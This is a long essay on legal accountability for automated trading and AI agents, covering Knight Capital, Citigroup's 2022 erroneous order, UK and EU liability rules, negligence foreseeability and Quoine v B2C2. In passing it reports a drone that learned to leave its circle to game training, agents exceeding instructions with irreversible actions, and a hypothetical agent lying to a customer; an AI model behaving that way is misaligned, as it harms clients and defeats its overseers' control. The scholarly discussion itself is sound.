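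It is hard to blame the technician much. People often miss one item out of eight, which is why a second person should check. Whoever moved the counter in 2005 was changing code that had been out of use for two years, and may have assumed it would never run again, though in that case it would have been sensible to delete it. The decision to reuse the flag looks worse to me, because it made the router's safety depend on a perfect installation. But whether whoever made it deserves blame depends on what they knew about Power Peg, which the order doesn't cover.

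Charging only the firm has some merit, since it avoids the scapegoating that Danaher worried about. But the firm's owners pay the penalty, while the managers who didn't spend enough on controls may lose nothing.

The Market Access Rule does single out one person, the chief executive, who must sign an annual certificate. The one Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed the controls were compliant. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar mistake. The SEC held Knight accountable for the defective certificate too, treating it as another violation by the firm.

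### Senior managers and reasonable steps

The UK tries harder to assign responsibility to individuals. Under its Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm must put a named person in charge of each key area of its business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, must approve each person, and a formal document sets out their responsibilities. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the FCA on AI in retail finance, explains that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in their own areas.

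The test is how well a manager managed the risk of surprises, and it doesn't require a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. Suppose the head of electronic trading at a firm like Knight couldn't read code, but had asked which systems could send orders without a working limit, paid for the missing controls, and insisted on a wider review after the $7.5 million loss. That manager would have a good answer for the regulator even if some strange bug later got through. A manager who had approved the annual review only because everyone else had would have a poor one. The bug might be a complete surprise in either case.

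Mills also thinks personal accountability can restrain firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of doing business. That seems right, provided regulators enforce it.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader's screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, which made the basket worth $444 billion.

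The trader then looked at a box that should have shown the total value. But a data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one. The box showed minus 58 million, the figure the trader expected to see.

A pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. Firmer blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. A second pop-up showed the value of what was left, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". An algorithm began selling the shares in small pieces, as its designers intended, and further controls suspended many of the orders. About 14 minutes after placing the order, the trader realised what had happened and cancelled it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen more than four percent below its previous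 close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Knight's software mishandled sensible customer orders, whereas Citigroup's algorithm worked properly on an absurd one. Yet at both firms the most important missing control was some form of automatic limit on the total. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but nobody had added it in London. At the start of the pandemic, Citigroup had also raised the price move that would suspend sales of a stock from 5 percent to 15 percent, and it hadn't reviewed the setting in the two years since. The team that normally watched for such problems was short-staffed and away that morning, and its stand-ins didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders.

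The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large financial firms, fined it another £33.9 million. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) is the harsher of the two regulators' notices. The PRA had repeatedly told Citigroup that its trading controls were poor, and it criticised the firm for testing each system separately without testing how an order would flow through all of them.

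The FCA accepted that Citigroup had committed the breaches "negligently or inadvertently". It counted this as a reason to treat them as less serious, but still placed them at the fourth of its five levels of seriousness. The lack of bad intention could reduce the fine, but it didn't excuse the firm.

Both regulators fined only the firm. The FCA blamed decisions and omissions that must have been someone's responsibility, such as the missing limit, the loosened control and a vacancy left open for a year. But its notice contains no finding on whether any senior manager had taken reasonable steps. The UK's regime makes it easier to identify whom to question, but it doesn't ensure that person is publicly held to account.

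### Rules that demand results

A regulator could make firms responsible for whatever their programs do. India's securities regulator, SEBI, came close to this in 2025, when it amended its rules to make regulated firms solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they use. The rule applies however widely a firm uses a tool and whether it built or bought it, so a broker can't defend a bad trade to SEBI by blaming the model's supplier.

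*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines similar demands in UK financial regulation and in data protection law. On paper, the reason a firm failed to achieve the required outcome doesn't matter. Regulators have sometimes applied the rules this way. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system flagged thousands of benefit claimants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to deploy the system and use its results.

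But Reed and colleagues argue that such rules are applied less strictly in practice. Regulators publish guidance, and a firm that has followed it can often expect to have to fix the problem but not be punished for it. Regulators also ask firms to set up risk management systems. Since even the best of these can only make failures rarer, it is awkward to punish a firm severely for one isolated failure. The firm is left with a duty of "due diligence", which is stricter than ordinary reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty.

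The Citigroup case fits this quite well. The FCA's rule requires effective controls to ensure that a firm's trading systems "prevent the sending of erroneous orders". If the rule were read literally, any erroneous order that got through would show a breach. But the FCA explained its expectations in terms of reasonable care and showed what was wrong with each control. The US rule needs no such softening because its text includes the words "reasonably designed".

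I think some softening is desirable, because firms would have less reason to be careful if careful and careless firms paid the same penalties. But regulators could end up rewarding paperwork. Even Knight had done an assessment and listed its controls.

Reed and colleagues point out another problem with monitoring, that it produces evidence against the firm. A firm that watches its systems closely may find a fault too late to prevent the harm but early enough for its records to show that it knew. For example, the SEC could cite Knight's 97 emails as a missed opportunity only because Knight's systems had sent them. The Market Access Rule partly addresses this by requiring regular reviews, so a firm that avoids looking for faults is already in breach.

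An agent built on someone else's model raises a difficulty Knight didn't face. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which the developer knows the model's weaknesses and the firm knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. Making the firm solely responsible, as India does, gives it a strong reason to question the supplier but doesn't make the supplier answer. A firm could demand information and promises in its contract, but Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of AI agents to resist because the agents' behaviour is so hard to predict. They would like regulation to cover suppliers too, with the firm still primarily responsible.

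For rules that require reasonable care, they suggest judging an AI system by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Firms already accept the risk that an employee might go rogue, and would have to accept the same risk with an agent. The test is workable for a single decision, such as whether a price was sensible. It is less helpful with something like Power Peg, whose individual orders could each have looked ordinary. The problem was that it sent millions of them in 45 minutes, which no human trader could have done.

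### Agents and the responsible person

Mills considers what happens to senior managers' accountability as AI does more of the work, and describes five roles a person might have. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and someone in the "consultant" role receives its recommendations and decides. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared. An observer sets limits, lets the AI act within them and watches the results.

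Mills finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three roles, but is more complicated to apply to approvers and much harder to apply to observers. The named manager is still accountable, but may find it hard to show that anyone had meaningful control. Mills warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible for what an AI system did, and cites Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's work on responsibility gaps in support.

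Trading firms reached the observer stage long ago. Nobody at Knight approved the router's child orders one by one, but the SEC could still hold the firm accountable because Knight could have set limits in advance and enforced them automatically. The same reasoning applies to many things a newer agent might do. It is harder to apply to conduct that no simple limit describes, such as an agent gradually changing how it trades as its supplier updates the model. A manager would then need to keep checking the agent after its release, and it isn't yet clear how much checking is enough.

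Firms told the review that they didn't want a different regime, but many wanted the FCA to explain what reasonable steps would involve. Mills recommends that the FCA do so and expect firms to monitor their systems in operation and detect when one moves outside its expected bounds. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) predicted that the regime would stay the same, with examples of good and poor practice to follow later in the year. The review also excluded wholesale markets, as JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* notes, so its conclusions apply to a firm like Knight only by analogy.

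Mills expects a firm that can't tell who would pay for an outside agent's mistake to insist that a human confirm every step. This would give the firm someone to hold responsible, but it might not make the trading much safer. Citigroup's trader had to click through two pop-ups, the second of which showed a total of about $196 billion.

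## What the law of negligence expects a designer to foresee

The SEC could penalise Knight without showing that anyone should have predicted the accident, but someone who sues a programmer for negligence usually has to show something similar. Heckman and Wobbrock (1999), in *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, explain that an injured person in the United States must prove that the designer failed to use reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the designer's legal responsibility, which usually extends only to reasonably foreseeable injuries. Good intentions are no defence, and failing to foresee the harm helps a designer only if a reasonable designer would not have foreseen it either.

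### The kind of harm and the way it happens

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where people were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work, made enquiries, concluded that the oil wouldn't burn on water and let the welding resume. Soon afterwards the oil caught fire, probably because molten metal had fallen on floating cotton waste, and the wharf burned.

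In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the owners of a wharf sued the company that had chartered a ship, after oil spilled from the ship caught fire and damaged the wharf. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, decided for the company. A reasonable person would have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but, on the evidence given, could not have foreseen a fire. Careless people therefore have to pay only for harm of a kind they should have foreseen.

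A designer needn't have foreseen how the harm would come about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh went on a break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore. A lamp fell down the hole, the paraffin turned to vapour and exploded, and one of the boys was badly burned. The House of Lords decided for the boy because, although the workers couldn't have foreseen an explosion, anyone could have foreseen that a child might get burned playing with a lamp.

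These two cases are reasonably consistent, but *Doughty v Turner* (1964) is harder to reconcile with them. Someone knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash could foreseeably have burned a person nearby, but no splash hurt anyone. A minute or two later, the cover reacted chemically with the heat, and the liquid erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal held that the employer wasn't liable, because nobody had known that the cover could do this. But the worker suffered the same kind of injury that a splash could have caused. The judges reached a different result from *Hughes* largely because they described the danger more narrowly.

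### How broadly to describe a loss

Suppose an agent learns in training to double its position after every loss, because this nearly always won the money back in the simulated market. In the real market the price keeps falling, and the agent loses $40 million of a client's money. The programmer's lawyer says nobody could have foreseen this strategy, while the client's lawyer says anyone could have foreseen runaway losses. Both may well be right. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects lawsuits over AI agents to depend on this disagreement, with plaintiffs describing the risk in general terms and defendants stressing the strange chain of events.

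American courts have no single rule for what a designer must foresee. Foreseeability can matter when a judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, and when a jury decides whether the defendant was careless and whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness. Abungu relies on a survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, who found that most state courts consider the particular injury or risk at the duty stage, while a handful consider only a general class of harm. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from that stage.

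Courts tend to take a broader view of foreseeable harm when judging carelessness. In an example of Cardi's, two equally drunk drivers are equally negligent, even though one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. But courts look more closely at the actual injury when deciding whether it was too remote, so the client with the doubling agent could prove that the programmer was careless and still lose.

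A fairly broad description of the foreseeable harm makes sense for trading agents. A cap on the agent's position would have stopped the doubling, and if the programmer should have installed one anyway, the cause of the loss matters little. But "the agent might lose money" is too broad, because it would make the programmer an insurer of the client's investments. "The agent might lose far more than the client agreed to risk" is specific enough to suggest a precaution.

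### What a precaution is worth

Foreseeing a danger doesn't oblige anyone to prevent it at any price. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore, Judge Learned Hand reduced the question to a formula. A person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

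Suppose a limit on an agent's total position costs $50,000 a year. Without it, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $460 million, roughly what Knight lost. The expected loss is $460,000 a year, more than nine times the cost of the limit, so leaving it out is negligent. The limit would be worth its cost as long as the annual chance of that loss was above 1 in 9,200.

Strictly, the burden should be compared with the loss the precaution would prevent. If the limit takes effect only after the agent has lost $60 million, it saves $400 million, which is still worth $400,000 a year. The burden should also include good trades the limit blocks. A limit so tight that it cost $600,000 a year in lost business would fail the test, and the designer should look for a looser one.

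It also matters who loses the money. Knight mostly lost its own, and a firm can't sue itself for negligence. The calculation works best when a company builds an agent for a client who would lose the $460 million.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and the probability will often be a guess. But the formula makes it harder to dismiss a danger just because it is unlikely.

A designer can be negligent even if nobody else in the business uses such limits. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm, and working radio receivers would have picked up a warning. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Hand held the owners liable anyway because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Custom is still useful evidence of what is reasonable, but Heckman and Wobbrock warn that designers can't rely on it in a field that changes quickly, where care that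 was good enough for primitive agents won't be good enough for their successors.

### Planning for what nobody can list

The Hand test gives an odd result if a designer applies it to one danger at a time. Suppose there are a thousand ways for an agent to lose $460 million, each with a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss from each is only $460 a year, so the designer could reasonably reject a separate $1,000 fix for every one of them. But the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 1,000, and a single limit costing $50,000 protects against all of them, as well as against dangers that aren't on the list.

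A designer who can't list everything an agent might do should therefore bound what it can do. For a trading agent, this might mean:

- capping its total position, its daily loss and the number of orders it can send in a minute;
- rejecting any order at a price far from recent trades;
- restricting which products it can trade;
- making it trade less, or stop, when its data is missing or the market looks unlike anything in its training;
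- letting a person switch it off and withdraw its access to the account;
- starting it with a small amount of money.

The designer also has to think about what happens when the agent stops. If it has bought one share and is about to sell another to offset the risk, stopping then could leave the client worse off.

In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, the lawyer Karnow (1996) doubted that constraints could solve the problem. He imagined Alef, an air traffic control system made up of many interacting programs. Alef might interpret an aircraft's sudden loss of height as a fuel problem when the aircraft had narrowly avoided a collision. Its owners could forbid each mistake after seeing it, but they wouldn't know in advance which mistakes it would make. Every constraint on the whole system would also remove some of the flexibility that made it worth having.

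Karnow accepts that this is a matter of degree, and the loss is usually much smaller for trading agents. An agent with a position limit can still find clever trades below it. A trading firm can also nearly always trade less, whereas an air traffic system has to deal with every aircraft already in the sky.

### Do the errors of learning machines escape the rule?

Karnow thought courts should treat the errors of a system like Alef as "superseding causes", events so unforeseeable that they free a careless person from liability for what follows, as a freak storm might. To be liable, a defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm that occurred, not just damage of some sort. Karnow also argued that when programs by many authors keep changing and interacting, no judge could pick out the one responsible.

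Karnow's alternative was a "Turing Registry". Developers would submit their agents for certification and pay a premium based on the risk, and the registry would compensate victims without deciding who was at fault. Karnow says the registry could predict an agent's risk, much as an insurer does. If so, the designer could presumably do the same, which comes very close to foreseeing the kind of harm the agent will cause. This undermines the argument that the registry is needed because the harm is unforeseeable, though the causes would still be difficult to separate.

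Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, accepts that the kind of harm is usually foreseeable. In 2016, the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move so strange that one expert took it for a mistake. Nobody could have predicted the move, but AlphaGo was still playing Go. If it had phoned in a bomb threat to avoid losing, that would have been unpredictable in a different sense. Similarly, when a medical program fails, the result is a wrong diagnosis or treatment, which is the kind of harm one would expect.

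Selbst still thinks victims will often lose. A doctor who uses a diagnostic program may be unable to tell which of its recommendations are wrong. If it was reasonable to use the program at all, a court can hold the doctor liable for every error or for none. Holding the doctor liable for every error would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault, which Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to want. They will therefore in effect treat AI errors as a new type of unforeseeable harm.

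This argument concerns tools that advise a person. Selbst contrasts them with an autonomous drone that Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey describe. Its trainers wanted it to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back to the middle, so it learned that the quickest way to the centre was to leave the circle. If the drone had only been advising a human pilot, the pilot would have ignored its advice to leave. No person reviews an autonomous trading agent's orders before they are sent, so its designer needs automatic checks to reject those a sensible person would refuse to send.

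Those checks can also partly resolve Selbst's dilemma. A court can hold someone liable for failing to limit the damage from errors without holding them liable for every error. A trader who can't tell which of a thousand price forecasts is wrong can still avoid staking the whole fund on one of them. Selbst's dilemma remains for losses within sensible limits, and it may be right to find nobody negligent for those.

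Selbst also expected the kind of harm to become harder to foresee as AI systems became less specialised. A language-model agent that can browse the web and send emails is much less specialised than AlphaGo or a program that only prices shares. But Selbst also observed that knowing a system could do anything might widen what counts as foreseeable.

Abungu thinks designers shouldn't be able to use an agent's unpredictability as a defence, because they chose it. Someone who uses reinforcement learning instead of something more transparent, such as a simple decision tree, gives up control of the strategy in return for better performance. That choice isn't necessarily careless, since most clients would prefer the learned agent if it made fewer expensive mistakes than the readable one. The argument is a better reason to expect more precautions from people who benefit from unpredictable agents.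 Abungu proposes that, only in cases of personal injury, courts recognise broad categories of foreseeable harm from AI agents, including harm from malfunction, misuse and misalignment (when an agent pursues something its makers didn't want).

*Locating fault for AI harms* (Fraser and Suzor, 2025) offers a "systems theory" of fault. Safety engineers who take a systems approach study how people, software and controls work together, instead of searching for one broken part. Reed and colleagues report that Fraser and Suzor argue accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. With a consumer trading agent, these are often split between the model's supplier and the broker, so a sensible court might ask whether the supplier should have warned the broker about the model's weaknesses, or whether the broker should have asked about them.

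### When everyone has read about the last accident

What people ought to foresee changes as they learn more. The *Wagon Mound* fire also damaged two ships, whose owners sued separately. Although the fire had been held unforeseeable in the earlier case, the owners won in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966) because they presented evidence that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known there was a small risk of fire. The Privy Council held that a reasonable person wouldn't ignore even a small risk that was so easy to avoid.

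*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. There are now published cases of agents exceeding their instructions and doing things that nobody could undo, so the paper argues that deployers ought to know about this kind of harm even if they can't predict what their own agent will do. It concludes that no responsible director could approve such an agent without limiting its authority and having a way to revoke that authority. Blycha and colleagues are promoting a technical system for doing this, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their legal reasoning is sound, though limited. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, should show whether one court considers an AI company's safeguards adequate.

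However, courts judge people by what they could have known at the time, so an accident reported in 2026 can't make a decision from 2024 careless. How closely the earlier accident resembles the later one also matters. A report that an agent deleted a company's files is a good reason to restrict what a trading agent can access, but it is little evidence of whether the agent will pay too much for shares.

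Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the people best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour have the least incentive to do so. The law partly addresses this by holding people to what they should have known, but if nobody ran a test, a victim may struggle to prove what it would have revealed. Rane suggests that courts also consider whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in the system's particular use, and whether a human can override the system. A victim could often answer both questions without seeing the developer's test results.

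### One customer or every copy

When a company sells thousands of copies of the same agent, a risk can look very different to the company than to a customer. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma imagines a rescue service that can save one person for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, which seems reasonable. But if a designer has to settle a hundred such choices in advance, always taking the chance would save 150 people on average, and almost certainly more than the 100 saved by always choosing the certain rescue.

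Thoma concludes that an agent acting for an individual user should sometimes be cautious, but that one acting for a designer or regulator who controls many copies should aim for the best average result. Caution for each customer can leave customers worse off in total, but aiming for the best average means that some customers suffer losses from gambles they would never have taken. Thoma thinks it may be unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only across all the copies.

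The rescue example assumes that outcomes are independent, which is often false in a market. Suppose 10,000 customers each have an agent with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $50,000. If the losses are independent, about ten customers a year will suffer one, for a total of $500,000. The supplier can hardly call these losses unforeseeable, even though each may look like a freak accident to the customer who suffers it.

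If instead one market event triggers the same mistake in every copy, there will probably be no losses for many years and then a loss of $500 million in a single day. The average is still $500,000 a year, so the simple Hand formula gives the same result in both cases. But a supplier that could easily compensate ten customers might go bankrupt compensating ten thousand. A careful designer would therefore want to limit what all the copies can do together as well as what each one can do.

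### "The AI did it" as a defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A programmer could still argue, for example, that no reasonable designer would have expected an agent to act as it did. The law therefore does not resolve most of the disagreement among Karnow, Selbst and Abungu.

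English law seems to be moving in a similar direction without new legislation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, circulated a draft statement on liability for AI harms in January 2026. It published the final version on 7 July, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding but is likely to be influential. The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains as including an unpredictable relationship between input and output.

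Under the final statement, as summarised in Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, developers and deployers are likely to be liable for harm that an AI causes when acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* adds that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain. A company that sells a purpose-built trading agent is therefore probably more exposed to liability than one whose general-purpose model a broker has turned into a trading agent.

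The taskforce also considered cases where several parties contribute to the harm. Normally a claimant must show that the harm wouldn't have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Burges Salmon notes that courts may instead ask whether the defendant "materially contributed" to it. This could help a customer whose loss came from a combination of a weak model, a missing limit and a vague instruction.

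The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further, because victims don't have to prove carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable if the product is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

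Surprise can still be a defence under the directive, but the test is very demanding. The manufacturer must generally show that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. It isn't enough that the defect surprised the company's own engineers, or even that it would have surprised most engineers.

### When the only damage is lost money

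The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, and only individuals can claim. It doesn't cover an ordinary trading loss, which lawyers call "pure economic loss" because the victim has lost money without suffering injury or property damage.

Negligence law often excludes financial losses that don't result from injury or property damage. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), careless contractors cut the power cable to a factory. The factory's owners recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit they would have made on it. They couldn't recover the profit on four more batches they would have melted while the power was off, although that loss was just as foreseeable.

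The usual reason given for limiting negligence claims over purely financial loss is that liability could otherwise spread without end. One bad trade can move a price, which can affect thousands of investors, their lenders and their employers. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Businesses can also use contracts to decide who bears a financial loss, whereas a pedestrian can't negotiate with every passing driver. And one trader's loss is often another's gain, as when an agent sells shares too cheaply and the buyer benefits.

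Product liability in the United States has a similar gap, because most states don't allow strict product liability claims for purely economic loss. Heckman and Wobbrock imagine "Stockbroker Stanley", an animated agent that recommends shares and can buy them for its users. Its advice is abysmal, and thousands of people lose money. Those users would normally need another basis for their lawsuit.

A person who loses money may have a claim against somebody who took responsibility for their finances. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that a person who gives careless advice can owe a duty to someone who relies on it, even if the only harm is financial. The bank in that case was not liable because it had disclaimed responsibility when it gave the advice. A broker might include a similar disclaimer in its terms of service, although consumer law may limit its effect. Clients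 usually have a contract with their broker and can sue if the broker breaches it, but a stranger on the other side of a trade is in a much weaker position.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants American courts to extend the duty of care to economic injury when a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind a language-model agent, behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. An agent that lied to a customer to get their savings would fit that description, but one that bought far too many shares by mistake probably wouldn't.

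## Quoine v B2C2: a court asks what the programmer knew

A stranger on the losing side of a bad trade can rarely sue for negligence, but contract law sometimes offers the simpler remedy of undoing the trade. Singapore's courts had to decide whether that remedy was available after a company's program sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 250 times its market price. The programs on both sides had followed their code, and no human on either side knew about the sale until it was over.

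### A password change and an empty order book

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was the exchange's main market maker, responsible for about 98 percent of market-making trades. Its Quoter program placed Quoine's own orders using prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English firm, made markets on 15 exchanges, including Quoine's. Maxime Boonen, one of its founders, had written nearly all of its trading software.

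The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on each side of the book, so an empty book would have made it stop. Boonen therefore gave it artificial "deep prices" to fall back on, as the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) explains. If the book emptied, the software would offer to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin; the market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04. Boonen had first set the price close to infinity, then at about 50 bitcoin. He chose 10 in June 2016, partly so that exchanges wouldn't reject the order, and he wanted a price that B2C2 "would not regret" if someone accepted it.

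On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to update the Quoter. The Quoter could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine had also disabled the message that would have reported the fault. Over the next six days, the order book emptied.

Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange monitored these loans by estimating what it would cost to buy the ether back at the prices in the order book. Late on 19 April, so few orders remained that the cost seemed to exceed what the customers could cover. The exchange automatically began buying ether on their behalf at the best price available. For Pulsar, it paid about 0.04 bitcoin per ether at first, then up to 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 pm, B2C2's orders to sell ether at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin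 arrived, and the exchange bought at those prices too.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. The trial judge counted seven trades, and the appeal judges counted 13. At the dollar values stored in B2C2's software, the ether was worth roughly $15,000 and the bitcoin $3.7 million. Pulsar owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had no check to stop it from spending about 3,000 on Pulsar's behalf.

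At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day. But its terms described a filled order as "irreversible", so B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine had posted a notice on its website reserving a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that the notice had never become part of the contract.

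The trial judge, Simon Thorley, listed several precautions that would probably have protected Quoine, including a block on abnormal prices and a trading halt when the order book was empty. Quoine could also have included a right to reverse abnormal trades in its contract, as other exchanges had done, but it didn't add one until that September.

### When a mistake undoes a contract

People are usually bound by what they appeared to agree to, whatever they privately thought. The law of unilateral mistake makes an exception when one party is mistaken and the other knows it. In an earlier Singapore case, a website offered printers at the wrong price, and a buyer who realised this alerted his friends, who also placed orders. The buyers couldn't enforce the sales.

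Singapore has two versions of the rule. At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Someone who deliberately ignores an obvious mistake counts as knowing about it. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, it can be enough that the other party should have known. That party must also have acted unconscionably, perhaps by keeping quiet about a suspected mistake. A court can then set the contract aside, but it may refuse if doing so would harm an innocent third party.

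At common law, the mistake must be about the terms of the contract, not the surrounding circumstances. The leading case is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer, thinking they were old, and received new ones. The trainer could escape the contract if the farmer knew the trainer thought he was being promised old oats, but not if the farmer knew only that the trainer thought the oats were old.

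These rules all depend on what somebody knew when the contract was made. At 11:52 pm on 19 April, nobody at B2C2 knew that the company was selling anything to Pulsar.

### What Boonen believed

B2C2's software was deterministic and had no mind of its own, so Thorley compared it to a kitchen blender or a robot that assembles cars. He therefore looked for the relevant knowledge at the programming stage, and asked what Boonen was thinking when he put the price of 10 bitcoin in the code.

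In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with this approach, but they extended it to cover anything that the programmer, or the person running the program, learned before the trade. Otherwise, someone who noticed that an exchange had broken down could leave a program running to profit from the failure and still claim to have written the code innocently.

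The majority's test was whether Boonen, when he set the deep price, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that a programmer would need to be Nostradamus to know about a mistake that hadn't happened yet. The majority replied that a programmer needn't foresee the details, because the legal test concerns the type of mistake. The test for foreseeable harm in negligence law is similar.

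Boonen passed both parts of the test. He knew that the order book might empty and that the software would then offer ether at 10 bitcoin. But he thought a sale at that price was unlikely, and he hadn't considered in any detail what might cause one. The judges accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in a volatile market. He also wanted to profit if something extraordinary happened, a motive Thorley called "opportunistic" but "in no respect sinister". There was no evidence that Boonen had noticed the exchange's problems before the trades.

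The majority also doubted that Pulsar and Tomita had made the kind of mistake the common law argument required. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and they were filled at that price. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange wouldn't break down, which is more like the trainer's mistake about the oats. This was enough to defeat the argument, whatever Boonen knew. Quoine therefore lost and owed B2C2 compensation, with the amount to be decided at a later hearing.

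In earlier sections, surprise was offered as an excuse for harm. Boonen had no harm to excuse, and the fact that he hadn't anticipated the trades helped B2C2 keep the profit from them. A more thoughtful programmer, who had realised that nobody would pay 10 bitcoin unless a system had failed, would have been in a weaker position. Under the majority's method, a court also considers what the programmer should have known, which reduces this problem. But to rely on that, Quoine would also have had to prove unconscionable conduct, which is difficult when the programmer has hardly thought about the matter.

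### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, thought Quoine should win. He agreed that the common law rule didn't apply, but he would have adapted the equitable one. Under his version, a court could undo the trades if any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could only have thought they resulted from a major error.

The answer was easy here because Boonen had recognised a breakdown when he saw the trades. He testified that, after finding no obvious fault, he had thought something incredible must have happened in the market. Lord Mance doubted that this thought could have lasted more than a second, since B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges that would have shown otherwise. The majority read the morning email differently, because it came after the trades and so couldn't show what Boonen knew beforehand. Its tone also suggested to them that he hadn't planned what had happened.

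Lord Mance thought it was artificial to ask about Boonen's beliefs in 2016 while ignoring the state of the market when the trades took place. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them don't agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction. He also didn't think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, since the trades would have been just as absurd if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter.

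The majority thought his test was the artificial one. The traders had chosen to deal through programs without agreeing on any chance for a human to review the results. A court that imagined such a review would add a protection to their agreement.

### The same trades with different facts

If Boonen had written a comment in the code beside the deep price saying "Nobody will pay this unless their system is broken, so let's collect," the majority would have had strong evidence that he knew about such mistakes and meant to exploit them. Quoine would still have had to argue that equity covers mistaken assumptions as well as mistaken terms, a question the majority left undecided. Lord Mance would have reached the same result, with one more reason.

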